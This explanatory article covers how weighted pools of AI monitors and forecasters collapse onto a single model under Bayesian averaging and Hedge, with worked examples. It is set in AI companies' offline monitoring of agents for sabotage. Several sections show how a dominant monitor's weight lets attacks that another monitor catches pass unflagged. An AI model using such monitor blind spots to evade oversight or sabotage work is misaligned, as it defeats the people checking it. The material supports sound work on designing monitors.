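# When one model dominates a weighted combination of AI monitors or forecasters

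## How are the judgements of several models combined into one?

People who rely on AI models for a judgement often ask several models instead of one. An AI company may use a handful of models to check its AI agents' work for signs of sabotage, and a forecasting firm may collect probabilities for an election result from a dozen models. The usual way to combine the answers is to give each model a weight, meaning a share of the influence on the combined answer, with larger weights for models with better records.

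A weighted combination is often sensible, but the best-known methods for setting the weights tend to give one model almost all of the weight, even when it is only slightly better than the others. The company then pays for several models and in effect uses one. That is the right result when the leading model is better on every kind of case, but it is dangerous when that model misses something one of the others would have caught.

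### Monitors and forecasters

A *monitor* is a system that checks an AI's output or action and returns a verdict, or a probability that something is wrong. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research institute GovAI, describes how AI companies use monitors on the agents that do their internal work. A separate AI model reads transcripts of an agent's actions and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then look at the flagged transcripts and decide what to do. The action has already taken place by the time anyone sees the flag. Some companies use several layers of checks. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read the agent's internal activations, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

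A *forecaster* is a system that gives a probability for an event whose outcome later becomes known. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecaster by its model version, its prompt and the information it has, so one model with two different prompts counts as two forecasters. The best AI forecasters are now about as good as professionals. In a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of ten professional human forecasters, a difference far from statistically significant. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind, so it matters a good deal which models are included and how much weight each one gets.

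People usually combine models because they make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the example of a meteorologist who must consult several weather models to tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. Peng and colleagues add that the strongest model may cost too much or run only on an outside provider's servers, and that a combination of weaker ones might do as well. Combining monitors has a slightly different aim, which is for one monitor to catch an attack that another misses.

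### What anyone learns about a model's mistakes

A forecasting question has a resolution date and a rule for settling the answer, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Once the outcome is known, every forecaster in the pool gets a score on that question, whatever probability it gave.

Monitors don't get this kind of feedback. A human can check whether a flagged action was a false alarm, but usually nobody checks the actions a monitor doesn't flag, so a missed attack looks the same in the records as a harmless action.

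Theorists call this situation apple tasting, because you learn whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, worked out how the missing feedback affects the number of mistakes a learner makes. In a very simple case, exactly one of infinitely many kinds of action is harmful, and the learner doesn't know which. With full feedback, the learner can let everything through, make one mistake when the harmful kind first appears, and never err again. If it finds out the truth only about actions it flags, letting everything through teaches it nothing, and it can keep missing the harmful kind. It has to risk some false alarms to find out which kind is harmful. In the worst case, even the best learner's expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of the number of cases.

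Companies partly get around this by writing synthetic attacks, which are transcripts of things a misaligned AI might do. The testers know the right answer in advance, so they can count a monitor's misses as well as its false alarms. A monitor's record therefore mostly covers attacks that somebody thought of, and GovAI warns that the counts are informative only if those attacks resemble real ones. It also found the published figures limited. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flagged synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags survived later filters and reached a human. OpenAI reported that its monitor caught everything that employees had flagged on their own, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

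### Scoring a probability

Weighting models by their records requires a numerical score for each record. *Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. If a monitor gives a probability of 0.8 that an action is harmful, and it is, the log loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22 nats. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The same judgement has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Lower is better on both scales.

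Both scores are also *proper*, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. Xu and colleagues write that proper scores discourage unjustified confidence.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a model gave a probability of 0.001 to something that then happened. Its Brier score on that case is 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. Its log loss is 6.9 nats, and log loss has no maximum. If the model averages 0.30 nats on its other cases, this one mistake adds as much to its total log loss as 23 of them.

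Suppose a company has three monitors, A, B and C, each of which returns a probability that an action is harmful. The company has scored all three on the same past cases, and their average log losses, invented for this example, are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.35 nats per case. Undoing the logarithm shows that A typically assigned a probability of about 74% to the correct answer, B about 72% and C about 70%. A monitor that always answered 0.5 would have an average log loss of 0.69, so all three are much better than guessing, and their scores are close together.

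The averages don't show which kinds of cases each monitor gets wrong. A might do badly on malicious code that looks like a routine bug fix, while C handles such code well but does badly on very long transcripts. C would then catch some attacks that A misses, even though C has the worst average of the three.

### Linear and log-odds pooling

Statisticians call the set of models a *pool*, and they have two standard ways of combining its probabilities once the weights are in place. *Linear pooling* takes the weighted average of the probabilities themselves:

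p = w_A·p_A + w_B·p_B + w_C·p_C

The weights are non-negative and normally sum to one. The method goes back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of work on the subject.

*Log-odds pooling*, which many authors call logarithmic pooling, first converts each probability p into its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, and they run off towards plus or minus infinity as p approaches 1 or 0. The method takes the weighted average of the log-odds, L, and converts it back into a probability:

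L = w_A·ln(p_A/(1 − p_A)) + w_B·ln(p_B/(1 − p_B)) + w_C·ln(p_C/(1 − p_C))

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

Linear and log-odds pooling give similar results for middling probabilities but differ a lot near 0 and 1. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, combine 0.3 and 0.8 with equal weights and get 0.55 from linear pooling and 0.57 from log-odds pooling. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives an example in which log-odds pooling combines 0.001 and 0.5 into about 0.03. Linear pooling gives 0.25. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) also describes how a very low probability from one expert carries through to the log-odds result, while linear pooling mostly averages it away.

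Tammet and colleagues argue that whether linear or log-odds pooling is correct depends on what the numbers stand for. Linear pooling is correct when exactly one of the models fits the case, nobody knows which, and each weight is the probability that its model is the one that fits. Equal-weight log-odds pooling is correct when, for example, the models are all repeating the same evidence.

Neither kind of pooling is correct when the models have seen independent evidence. If the starting probability was one half, the right method is then to multiply their odds, which combines 0.3 and 0.8 into 0.63. The difference is larger when the models agree. If two monitors each reach 0.8 from unrelated clues, the combined probability should be 0.94, but both kinds of pooling leave it at 0.8. Peng and colleagues drop the requirement that weights sum to one, so a log-odds pool can give a more extreme probability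 than any of its members.

These differences are easy to overlook in testing. If the cut-off is 0.5, then 0.55, 0.57 and 0.63 all count as "yes", so a test that only counts right and wrong verdicts can't distinguish the rules, as Tammet and colleagues point out. In monitoring, the cut-off will often be much lower than 0.5, because missing an attack can be far worse than taking up a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

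### Weight and stated confidence

One model can dominate a pool by having a large weight, which is based on its performance on past cases and applies to every new case. A model can also dominate by giving an extreme probability on the present case, even if its weight is no larger than the others'. A model's *stated confidence* on a case is how close its probability is to 0 or 1. People easily confuse the two ways of dominating because "the most confident model wins" could describe either.

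Suppose the company sends an action to human review whenever the combined probability of harm is above 0.2. An action comes in. B gives it a 0.15 chance of being harmful and C gives it 0.70. The result depends on A's probability, on A's weight and on the pooling method:

| Weights of A, B and C | A's probability | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
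| Equal | 0.0001 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

When the weights are equal and A gives a moderate probability, C's alarm is enough to send the action to a human. If A has a weight of 0.98, C's alarm is no longer enough, whichever pooling method the company uses. If the weights are equal but A's probability is 0.0001, C's alarm is insufficient only under log-odds pooling. A probability of exactly 0 is the limiting case, because its log-odds are infinite. Peng and colleagues follow the convention of returning 0 for the whole pool if any model gives 0 and none gives 1.

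The two problems need different fixes. A gentler rule for learning the weights can keep one model from getting a weight of 0.98, but it doesn't stop a model from giving a probability of 0.0001 on a case it has misread. Setting a minimum probability prevents that extreme value but doesn't lower the weight.

One divided by the sum of the squared weights, 1/Σw², summarizes how evenly the weights are spread. (Economists use the same sum of squared shares to measure how concentrated a market is.) Three equal weights give 3. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give about 2.2. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 1.04, and a value that close to 1 indicates *weight collapse*, where one model holds nearly all the weight.

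The measure depends only on the weights. It is still 3 in the example where A gives 0.0001 and the weights are equal, although A's judgement decides the result there under log-odds pooling. It would also be 3 if B and C were exact copies of A.

### Defence in depth

Copies are a problem because people want a set of monitors to provide *defence in depth*, in which harm occurs only if several protections all fail. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* applies the term to the company's protections throughout a model's life: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while only staff use the model, and safeguards against misuse once outsiders use it.

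If three monitors each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten still gets past, and two of the monitors add nothing. Real monitors presumably fall somewhere in between. One has to measure how much their misses overlap, because this can't be calculated from their individual miss rates.

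The figure of one in a thousand also depends on each monitor being able to stop an attack by itself, which a pool doesn't guarantee. In the example above, C's 0.70 was enough to trigger a review when the weights were equal and A's answer was moderate. Once A had 0.98 of the weight, the combined figure under linear pooling would have been about 0.11, well short of the cut-off, even if C had given the action a probability of 1.

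## How do Bayesian averaging and multiplicative weights hand control to one model?

A company can end up giving A 98% of the weight without anyone deciding to. If it starts its three monitors on equal weights and updates them after every case whose answer it knows, A can reach 0.98 after about 130 cases, even though A's average log loss is only 0.03 nats lower than B's. The two best-known updating rules both do this: *Bayesian model averaging* (BMA), which comes from probability theory, and *multiplicative weights*, also called Hedge, which comes from the study of repeated predictions and bets. With log loss and a learning rate of one, they are the same rule.

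### The Bayesian update

BMA assumes that exactly one model in the pool is the true source of the data. Monitor A, for example, would be the true model if every action were harmful with exactly the probability that A assigns. A model's weight is the probability that it is the true one, given the outcomes so far. If the company has no reason to prefer any of its three monitors, each starts with a weight of one third.

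Bayes' rule gives the update. If A is the true model, the outcome had the probability that A gave it, so

new weight of A = (old weight of A × probability A gave to the outcome) / S

where S is the sum of the same product over all the models. Dividing by S makes the new weights sum to one.

Suppose A, B and C give probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 that the first action is harmful, and it turns out to be. Multiplying each probability by one third and adding the results gives S = 0.6, and the new weights are 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The second action turns out to be harmless, an outcome to which the monitors had given probabilities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8. S is now 0.79 and the weights become 0.39, 0.38 and 0.23, so B has almost caught up with A.

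After many cases, a model's weight is proportional to its starting weight times the product of the probabilities it gave to what happened. *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth, 2024) gives the general formula, which also covers models with adjustable parameters. A fixed monitor has none, so the simple product is enough.

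### The multiplicative update

Computer scientists arrived at a similar rule from a different question. They asked how someone with a pool of advisers can do nearly as well as the best one without knowing which one that is or assuming anything about how the outcomes arise.

An early method takes a majority vote and drops every adviser who makes a mistake. If one of N advisers is perfect, the vote is wrong at most log₂ N times. If none is perfect, the pool eventually empties. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) proposed the rule that now concentrates weight on one model. Instead of dropping a mistaken adviser, the rule multiplies that adviser's weight by a fixed number below one, so no single error removes anyone.

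Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) gives a general construction that includes both the weighted majority rule and Bayes' rule. His later *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* credits DeSantis and colleagues with an earlier worst-case analysis of the Bayesian rule for log loss.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, extended the method to any loss between 0 and 1 and named it Hedge. They describe a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets his friends bet for him, splitting his stake among them according to how well each is doing. He hopes to win nearly as much as if he had bet everything with the luckiest friend. After each race, Hedge multiplies a friend's weight by β raised to the power of that friend's loss, where β is between 0 and 1. Most authors now write β as exp(−η), which gives

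new weight of A = old weight of A × exp(−η × loss of A) / S

where S again makes the weights sum to one. The number η is the *learning rate*, and it sets how strongly one loss changes the weights.

Under log loss, a model that gave the outcome probability p has its weight multiplied by exp(−η × (−ln p)), or p^η. With η = 1 the multiplier is p, which is the Bayesian update. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) makes the same observation. If η is below one, a better forecast raises a model's relative weight by less. A model that gave the outcome 0.8 gains a factor of 2 on a model that gave it 0.4 when η = 1, but only a factor of 1.4 when η = 0.5.

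Bayesian averaging assumes that one of several hidden experts generates the data. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) proves that when this assumption holds, the Bayesian mixture achieves the lowest possible average log loss, and its weights follow the multiplicative rule with a learning rate of one.

### How a small lead becomes nearly all the weight

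To see how fast the weights move apart, divide A's weight by B's. Both contain the same S, which cancels. If the two started equal, then after t cases

w_A / w_B = exp(η × (L_B − L_A)) = exp(η × t × Δ)

where L_A and L_B are the total losses so far and Δ is the average gap per case.

A small lead in average loss is enough for one model to dominate, because the weights depend exponentially on total loss. Even if A's average loss stays only 0.03 nats below B's, the gap between their totals grows by 0.03 nats with every case. At η = 1, A's weight relative to B's doubles about every 23 cases. After 200 cases, A has about 403 times B's weight and about 22,000 times C's.

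| Cases scored | A | B | C | 1/Σw² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 1.11 |
| 200 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 1.005 |

The table assumes that the average gaps are the same at every stage. In a real record, the gaps would vary more, because one confident mistake can add several nats to a model's loss.

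Against B alone, A reaches 99% of the weight when its weight is 99 times B's. That takes ln 99/(ηΔ) cases, or 4.6/0.03, which is about 153. A gap of 0.1 nats would take 46 cases, and a gap of 0.01 nats would take 460. Even a gap of 0.001 nats, roughly the difference between typically giving the right answer a probability of 74.1% and 74.0%, would take only about 4,600. With a large test set, a company can therefore see the weights collapse onto one model over a difference that would never matter in practice. Reichelt and colleagues write that, apart from a few special cases, BMA weights always end up on a single model as the data grow, so BMA selects one model instead of averaging several.

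The formula also treats every scored case as new evidence. Suppose the company's testers add a lightly reworded copy of each of their 200 cases, and the monitors respond to the copies just as they did to the originals. The testers have learned almost nothing, but t has doubled, so the ratio between A and B is squared, going from about 400 to about 163,000. This could easily happen with synthetic attacks, which testers may produce in large numbers from a few templates.

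### A guarantee for log loss

Theorists are comfortable with this behaviour because it comes with a guarantee. If BMA gives N models equal starting weights and combines their forecasts by linear pooling, its total log loss is at most the best model's total plus ln N. This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary has chosen, and it doesn't require any of the models to be true.

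*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a short proof, and the two-case example above shows most of its steps. The sum S in each update is the probability that the linear pool gave to the outcome. The pool gave 0.6 to the first outcome and 0.79 to the second, for a product of 0.473. This is also the average of the three monitors' own products over the two cases, which are 0.56, 0.54 and 0.32.

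This is no coincidence. Let P_i be the product of the probabilities that model i has given to the outcomes so far, and let Z be the sum of these products over all the models. Before any cases, each P_i is 1 and Z is N. On each case, the pool's probability for the outcome equals the new Z divided by the old Z. When one multiplies these fractions together, everything cancels except the last Z and the first, so

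pool's product = (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_N) / N

The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the pool's product is at least P_best/N. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the guarantee:

L_pool ≤ L_best + ln N

For three monitors, ln N is 1.10 nats, however many cases there are. In the running example, A's total loss after 200 cases is 60 nats and the pool's is 61.1, so not knowing in advance that A was best adds about 0.0055 nats per case to the pool's loss.

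The same equation also limits how well the pool can do. An average can't be larger than its largest member, so the pool's product can't exceed P_best. The total log loss of a BMA pool therefore always lies between the best model's total log loss and that loss plus ln N. B and C protect the company against picking the wrong monitor at the start, but under BMA they can't make the pool better than A over the whole record.

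### The best mixture can be far better than the best model

A pool with fixed weights has no such ceiling. Suppose a company has two other monitors, D and E, and 200 cases, of which 110 are code changes and 90 are long transcripts. D gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 on code and 0.2 on transcripts, and E does the reverse.

D's total log loss is 150.5 nats and E's is 181.7. BMA ends by giving E a weight of about three in a hundred trillion, and the pool's total loss is 151.2 nats, which is within ln 2 of D's, as guaranteed. If the company had kept the weights equal, the linear pool would have given the right answer, 0.575, every time, and its total loss would have been 110.7 nats, about 40 less than with BMA.

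*Soft-Bayes* (Orseau, Lattimore and Legg, 2019) describes matching the best fixed mixture of experts as a more demanding goal than matching the best single expert. According to the paper, a Bayesian has no reason to expect Bayesian model averaging to achieve this goal, because the method assumes that one of the models is true, and a mixture isn't one of the models. The paper adds that the difference matters under log loss, because there may be no expert that is good all the time, and a single bad round can add a very large loss.

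D and E are an extreme, invented example, but mixtures sometimes match or beat the best model in practice. Peng and colleagues found that 11 of 16 groups of AI forecasters contained a pair of weaker forecasters whose linear pool, with weights learned from separate data, did at least as well as the group's strongest forecaster.

### Failures that the guarantee allows

The guarantee only limits how much worse the pool does than its best model, so it doesn't help when every model fails. If A, B and C all assign a probability of 0.01 to an attack being harmful, they and the pool each lose 4.6 nats on that case, and the pool's gap to the best monitor stays the same.

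The guarantee also covers only the total. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) notes that Hedge's guarantee doesn't limit how badly the combination does on any single stream of forecasts. A company watching for sabotage may care more about one disastrous case than about average performance over ten thousand.

Suppose that after 200 cases someone starts making attacks that A and B miss and C catches. A and B give each attack a 0.01 probability of being harmful, and C gives 0.9. The pool gives the first attack a probability of about 0.01, far below the company's cut-off of 0.2 for human review. If the company then learns that the action was an attack, C's weight relative to A's grows by a factor of 90, but C's weight started so low that the pool gives the second attack only about 0.014. If the company also learns that the second action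 was an attack, C's share of the weight rises to about 27%, and the pool gives the third attack 0.25, which is enough for a review.

So a neglected monitor can regain control fairly quickly, here after two missed attacks. But the weights change only if somebody checks those two actions, which the pool didn't flag. Otherwise C's weight stays at 0.00005 and the third attack gets through too.

### The learning rate

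Hedge can use a smaller learning rate than one, and for many losses the theory recommends it. When every loss lies between 0 and 1, Hedge's total loss over T cases is at most

L_best + ln N/η + ηT/8

Here Hedge's loss on a case is the weighted average of the models' losses. For the Brier score, the linear pool's own loss is never higher than that average, so the limit applies to the pool too. The two extra terms pull in opposite directions. The first is large when η is small, because the weights then take a long time to find the best model. The second is large when η is large, because the weights then overreact to individual cases. The sum is smallest at

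η = √(8 ln N/T)

and the limit becomes L_best + √(T ln N/2). The proof in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* follows the one for log loss, with an inequality for bounded losses that adds η²/8 per case to the account.

Log loss has no maximum, so this second guarantee doesn't apply to it. Suppose the company uses the Brier score, and A's average loss is 0.03 lower than B's and 0.05 lower than C's. With three monitors and 10,000 cases, the recommended η is about 0.03, and Hedge's total loss is at most 74 above A's, or 0.0074 per case. A needs about 5,200 cases to hold 99% of the weight it shares with B, compared with 153 at a learning rate of one. But after all 10,000 cases, A's weight is 0.9999.

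The tuned rate therefore slows collapse but doesn't prevent it. With the formula for η substituted into the weight ratio, the exponent ηTΔ becomes Δ × √(8T ln N), which still grows with T, but more slowly. A finishes with a weight of 0.71 if the company plans for 200 cases and tunes η accordingly, and with 0.94 if it plans for 1,000.

Companies rarely know in advance how many cases they will score. *From Many Models, One* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Li, 2026) describes a version of Hedge that doesn't need this number because it lowers the learning rate with each case, for instance to 2√(ln N/t) at case t. In the same example, this version leaves A with about 0.998 of the weight after 10,000 cases.

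In some cases there are theoretical reasons to use a higher rate, which makes collapse happen sooner. Freund and Schapire show that a higher rate gives a better guarantee if the best model's total loss is known to be small. If the company knew that its best monitor would lose at most 300 over the 10,000 cases, their formula would give an η of about 0.08, nearly three times the rate above, and the limit on the extra loss would fall from 74 to about 27. For the Brier score, a method can keep the extra loss below a limit that, like the one for log loss, doesn't grow with T, and it can do so with a rate that stays constant however long the record becomes. The time to collapse then depends only on the gap, as it does in BMA.

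A learning rate of zero keeps the weights equal, and a very large one puts all the weight on whichever model has the lowest total loss so far. Theorists call this second strategy *Follow-the-Leader*, and it can fail badly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives an example with two advisers, one of whom always predicts 0 and the other always 1, while the outcomes alternate between 1 and 0. If ties go to the first adviser, Follow-the-Leader is wrong every time, because each outcome leads it to pick the adviser that will be wrong next. Either adviser alone would be wrong only half the time.

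Follow-the-Leader can also do very well on real data. Ballarin and colleagues combined neural network forecasts of quarterly US GDP growth in several ways. Follow-the-Leader and a version of Hedge that tunes its own learning rate had substantially lower squared errors than individual networks and conventional combinations, including simple averages. Concentrating on the current leader makes sense when the same model keeps winning, which fits their theoretical finding that Follow-the-Leader's extra loss is small when the lead rarely changes.

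### When no model takes over

One model gets 99% of the weight against a rival only when η × t × Δ is above about 4.6, so the weights stay spread out if any of the three factors is small enough.

The company may have few scored cases because it has just started or because outcomes arrive late. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* gives an example in which the combination kept half its weight on a poor forecaster until the 96th forecast, because no outcomes had come in before then. If AI forecasters answer questions about events a year away, their weights could stay near their starting values for most of that year.

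A very small learning rate also keeps one model from dominating. With η = 0.001 and a gap of 0.03, A has only 57% of the weight against B after 10,000 cases. But the weights then change very little with the record, so a monitor much worse than the others would keep a large share for a long time. The first term of the guarantee, ln N/η, would also be about 1,100.

The average gap can stay near zero because the leader keeps changing. Suppose D and E monitor alternating code changes and transcripts, 100 of each. D's weight rises to 0.83 after each code change and returns to 0.5 after each transcript, so neither monitor ever takes over. But BMA's total log loss is still 166.1 nats, the same as D or E alone, because it always raises D's weight just before a case that suits E. Equal weights would again have scored 110.7. Hedge with η = 0.1 scores about 116 because it barely moves the weights.

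This happens only when the lead changes often. If A outperforms B by 0.03 nats per case for 200 cases, and B then outperforms A by the same amount, B takes another 200 cases to draw level. Littlestone and Warmuth already had a variant for such situations, which never lets a weight fall below a set minimum.

BMA can also give one of two equally good models nearly all the weight by chance. This doesn't happen with exact copies, which always have equal weights because their losses are identical on every case. But when two different models are equally good in the long run, one will usually do better than the other on any single case, and these differences add up to a random drift in the totals. Suppose the difference on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and the cases are independent. After 400 cases, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of 10 nats. The chance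 that it exceeds 4.6 nats in either direction, which gives one model over 99% of the weight, is about 65%. The lead will eventually reverse if the company keeps scoring cases, but chance decides which model is in control at any given moment. Reichelt and colleagues warn that the winner can change completely with a fresh set of data from the same source.

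## Does a weight near one mean the model is right?

After 200 cases, monitor A has a weight of 0.9975. In Bayesian model averaging, this is the probability that A is the true source of the data, assuming that one of the three monitors is. If none of them is, A can reach 0.9975 by being slightly less wrong than B and C, or by luck, so the company can't conclude from the weight alone that A is almost certainly right.

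### Closed, complete and open pools

Statisticians distinguish three situations, using names from a 1994 book by Bernardo and Smith in which M stands for the set of models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) calls a problem *M-closed* if the true source is one of the models in the pool, although nobody knows which. The problem is *M-complete* if people can conceive of the true source but it isn't in the pool, perhaps because it is too complicated to use. It is *M-open* if nobody can specify the true source, which *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) says can happen for ordinary reasons such as a lack of time or expertise. *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that statisticians don't fully agree on where M-complete ends and M-open begins. Both are cases of *misspecification*, which means that no model in the pool is the true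 source.

A pool of monitors is almost never M-closed. For A to be the true source, 30% of the actions it rates at 0.3 would have to be harmful, and B's and C's answers would have to add nothing to A's. If C catches attacks that A misses, A isn't the true source. People usually run several monitors because each may catch attacks that the others miss, which is also a reason to think that none of them is exactly right. Tests with synthetic attacks are arguably M-complete, because the testers know how they made the attacks, but real sabotage is M-open, because nobody can write down the process that leads an AI agent to misbehave.

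BMA works very well when the problem is M-closed. Suppose a box contains two coins, one that lands heads with probability 0.2 and one with probability 0.8. Someone draws a coin and tosses it. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.2 coin by 4, and each head divides them by 4. Ten tosses of the 0.2 coin will typically give two heads and eight tails, which puts the odds in its favour at 4⁶, or 4,096 to one. In this case, a weight near one means the model is right. Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, found that BMA is never worse than stacking when the true model is in the pool, and often better, provided that the noise isn't out of proportion to the effects.

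### The nearest model

When the true source isn't in the pool, the weight normally goes to the model nearest the truth as the data grow. The measure of nearness is *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. If an event has a true probability q and a model gives it p, the divergence is

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This divergence is the model's expected log loss minus the expected log loss of someone who knew q. It is zero only if p equals q. With many cases, we average it over them. The difference between two models' divergences is therefore the difference between their expected log losses, as Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) point out in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. If the averages in the record are accurate, A is 0.03 nats closer to the truth than B.

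The company can't calculate A's divergence using only A's record. If A's average log loss of 0.30 nats is the best achievable on such hard cases, its divergence is zero. But if a perfect forecaster would lose only 0.05 nats, A's divergence is 0.25 nats. BMA gives A the same weight either way. The weights would also be the same if every monitor had lost an extra nat on every case.

A monitor's own probabilities provide a partial check, because they imply how large its loss should be. A monitor that always answers 0.05 or 0.95 should average about 0.20 nats if those probabilities are right. If it averages 0.30, it is wrong on about 8% of cases instead of 5%, so it can't be the true source, whatever its weight. Grünwald and van Ommen make a similar comparison for squared errors, calling a model reliable if it correctly predicts the size of its own errors. A monitor can pass this test and still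 miss a whole kind of attack if that kind is rare enough in the record.

### A fair coin and two wrong models

Now suppose the coin didn't come from the box and is fair. One model still gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8, so they are equally wrong, each with a divergence of 0.22 nats. The log odds between them go up or down by ln 4, or 1.39, with every toss. This is a random walk, so its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

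After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 10. With 45 heads and 55 tails, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, in favour of the 0.2 model, and with 55 heads they are the same in favour of the 0.8 model. About 37% of runs produce odds at least this extreme for either model, and in about 76% of runs one model has more than 99% of the weight. The pool then gives heads a probability close to 0.2 or 0.8, whereas equal weights would have given exactly 0.5.

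The million-to-one odds correctly compare the two coins in the box, but they don't show whether either is the coin being flipped. If the coin were certain to be one of the two, 45 heads would be overwhelming evidence for the 0.2 coin. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, calls BMA "soft model selection" for this reason. In his view, its only flaw is that people believe it is a method for combining models.

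A million to one is also far too low if the 0.2 model is right. A coin with that bias would typically give 20 heads and 80 tails, which would make the odds 4⁶⁰. With 45 heads, the log-odds are more than six standard deviations below the value expected under that model. *Stochastic Bayes factors* (2026) turns this comparison into a general test. The *Bayes factor* is the probability one model gave to all the data, divided by the probability the other gave. With equal starting weights, it equals the ratio of their BMA weights. The test compares the observed Bayes factor with the values expected if each model in turn were true. If the observed value fits neither model, as here, the true source is probably not in the pool.

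A company could run this test on its monitors without collecting new cases. It would treat A's probabilities as the truth, simulate outcomes from them many times, and see how large a lead A usually has over B.

### Overconfident before it is reliable

Biologists met this problem when they began using Bayesian methods to work out how species are related. The first calculation used only 739 positions in the DNA of five great ape species, yet it gave one evolutionary tree a probability of 0.9999. Later analyses gave extreme probabilities to conflicting trees, depending on which species the biologists included or whether they used protein or DNA sequences. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, attribute these results to how Bayesian methods choose between wrong models.

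In one example, a fair coin is tossed and two models put the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the chance that both models still have at least 1% of the weight is 27%. After a million tosses it is below 1%, although neither model is closer to the truth. One model takes nearly all the weight in this way when the models are equally wrong and make different predictions. If the best-fitting versions of two models make the same predictions, the weights can still vary from one dataset to another, but it hardly matters which model gets more weight.

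Real models are rarely equally wrong, so Yang and Zhu also compare 0.42 with 0.6. The 0.42 model is nearer the truth, and its weight is certain to approach one as the tosses accumulate. But after 1,000 tosses, the 0.6 model has more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of datasets. The worse model gets that much weight in over 1% of datasets at every size from 36 to 11,611 tosses. Yang and Zhu write that the method can become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem doesn't arise when both models err in the same direction, as with 0.4 and 0.42.

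The same can happen to A and B. Suppose A's long-run advantage is 0.03 nats per case, and the difference on a single case has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. After 153 cases, there is a 50% chance that A has more than 99% of the weight the two share, and about a 7% chance that B, the worse monitor, does. B's chance is highest around this point and falls to about 1.4% after 1,000 cases.

Yang and Zhu acknowledge that one can defend these results by arguing that Bayesian theory correctly summarizes the evidence for the models it is given, so perhaps the user is at fault for leaving out the true one. They reply that scientists have already spent three decades improving their models of evolution, and that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is a bad property in any method. Their reply seems even stronger for monitors, because nobody knows how to build the true one.

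### Nine models of the economy

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same instability in published research. Their first case is the Smets-Wouters model of seven economic time series, the usual starting point for the models that central banks use to analyse policy. Smets and Wouters had compared a base version with eight variants that fix some of its parameters. One variant had a weight of 0.99 and the base version had 0.01.

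Oelrich and colleagues tested this result with a *bootstrap*, which makes new datasets by drawing observations from the original at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Because economic data are ordered in time, they drew blocks of consecutive observations. They made 1,000 datasets and recalculated the weights for each. One model had more than 0.99 of the weight in only 35% of the datasets, and five different models reached that level across those datasets. Smets and Wouters also seem to have given the 0.99 little importance, since they kept using the base version.

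In the second case, from neuroscience, researchers had scanned the brains of people listening to speech and wanted to know which of three regions the sound signal enters first. There were seven possible answers, since the signal might enter one region, two or all three. One of the single-region answers had a weight of 1.00 to two decimal places. Oelrich and colleagues removed a duplicated subject, which left 25, and resampled the subjects 10,000 times. Most of the resamples strongly supported the same region, but a noticeable share conclusively supported another. Relatively few were inconclusive.

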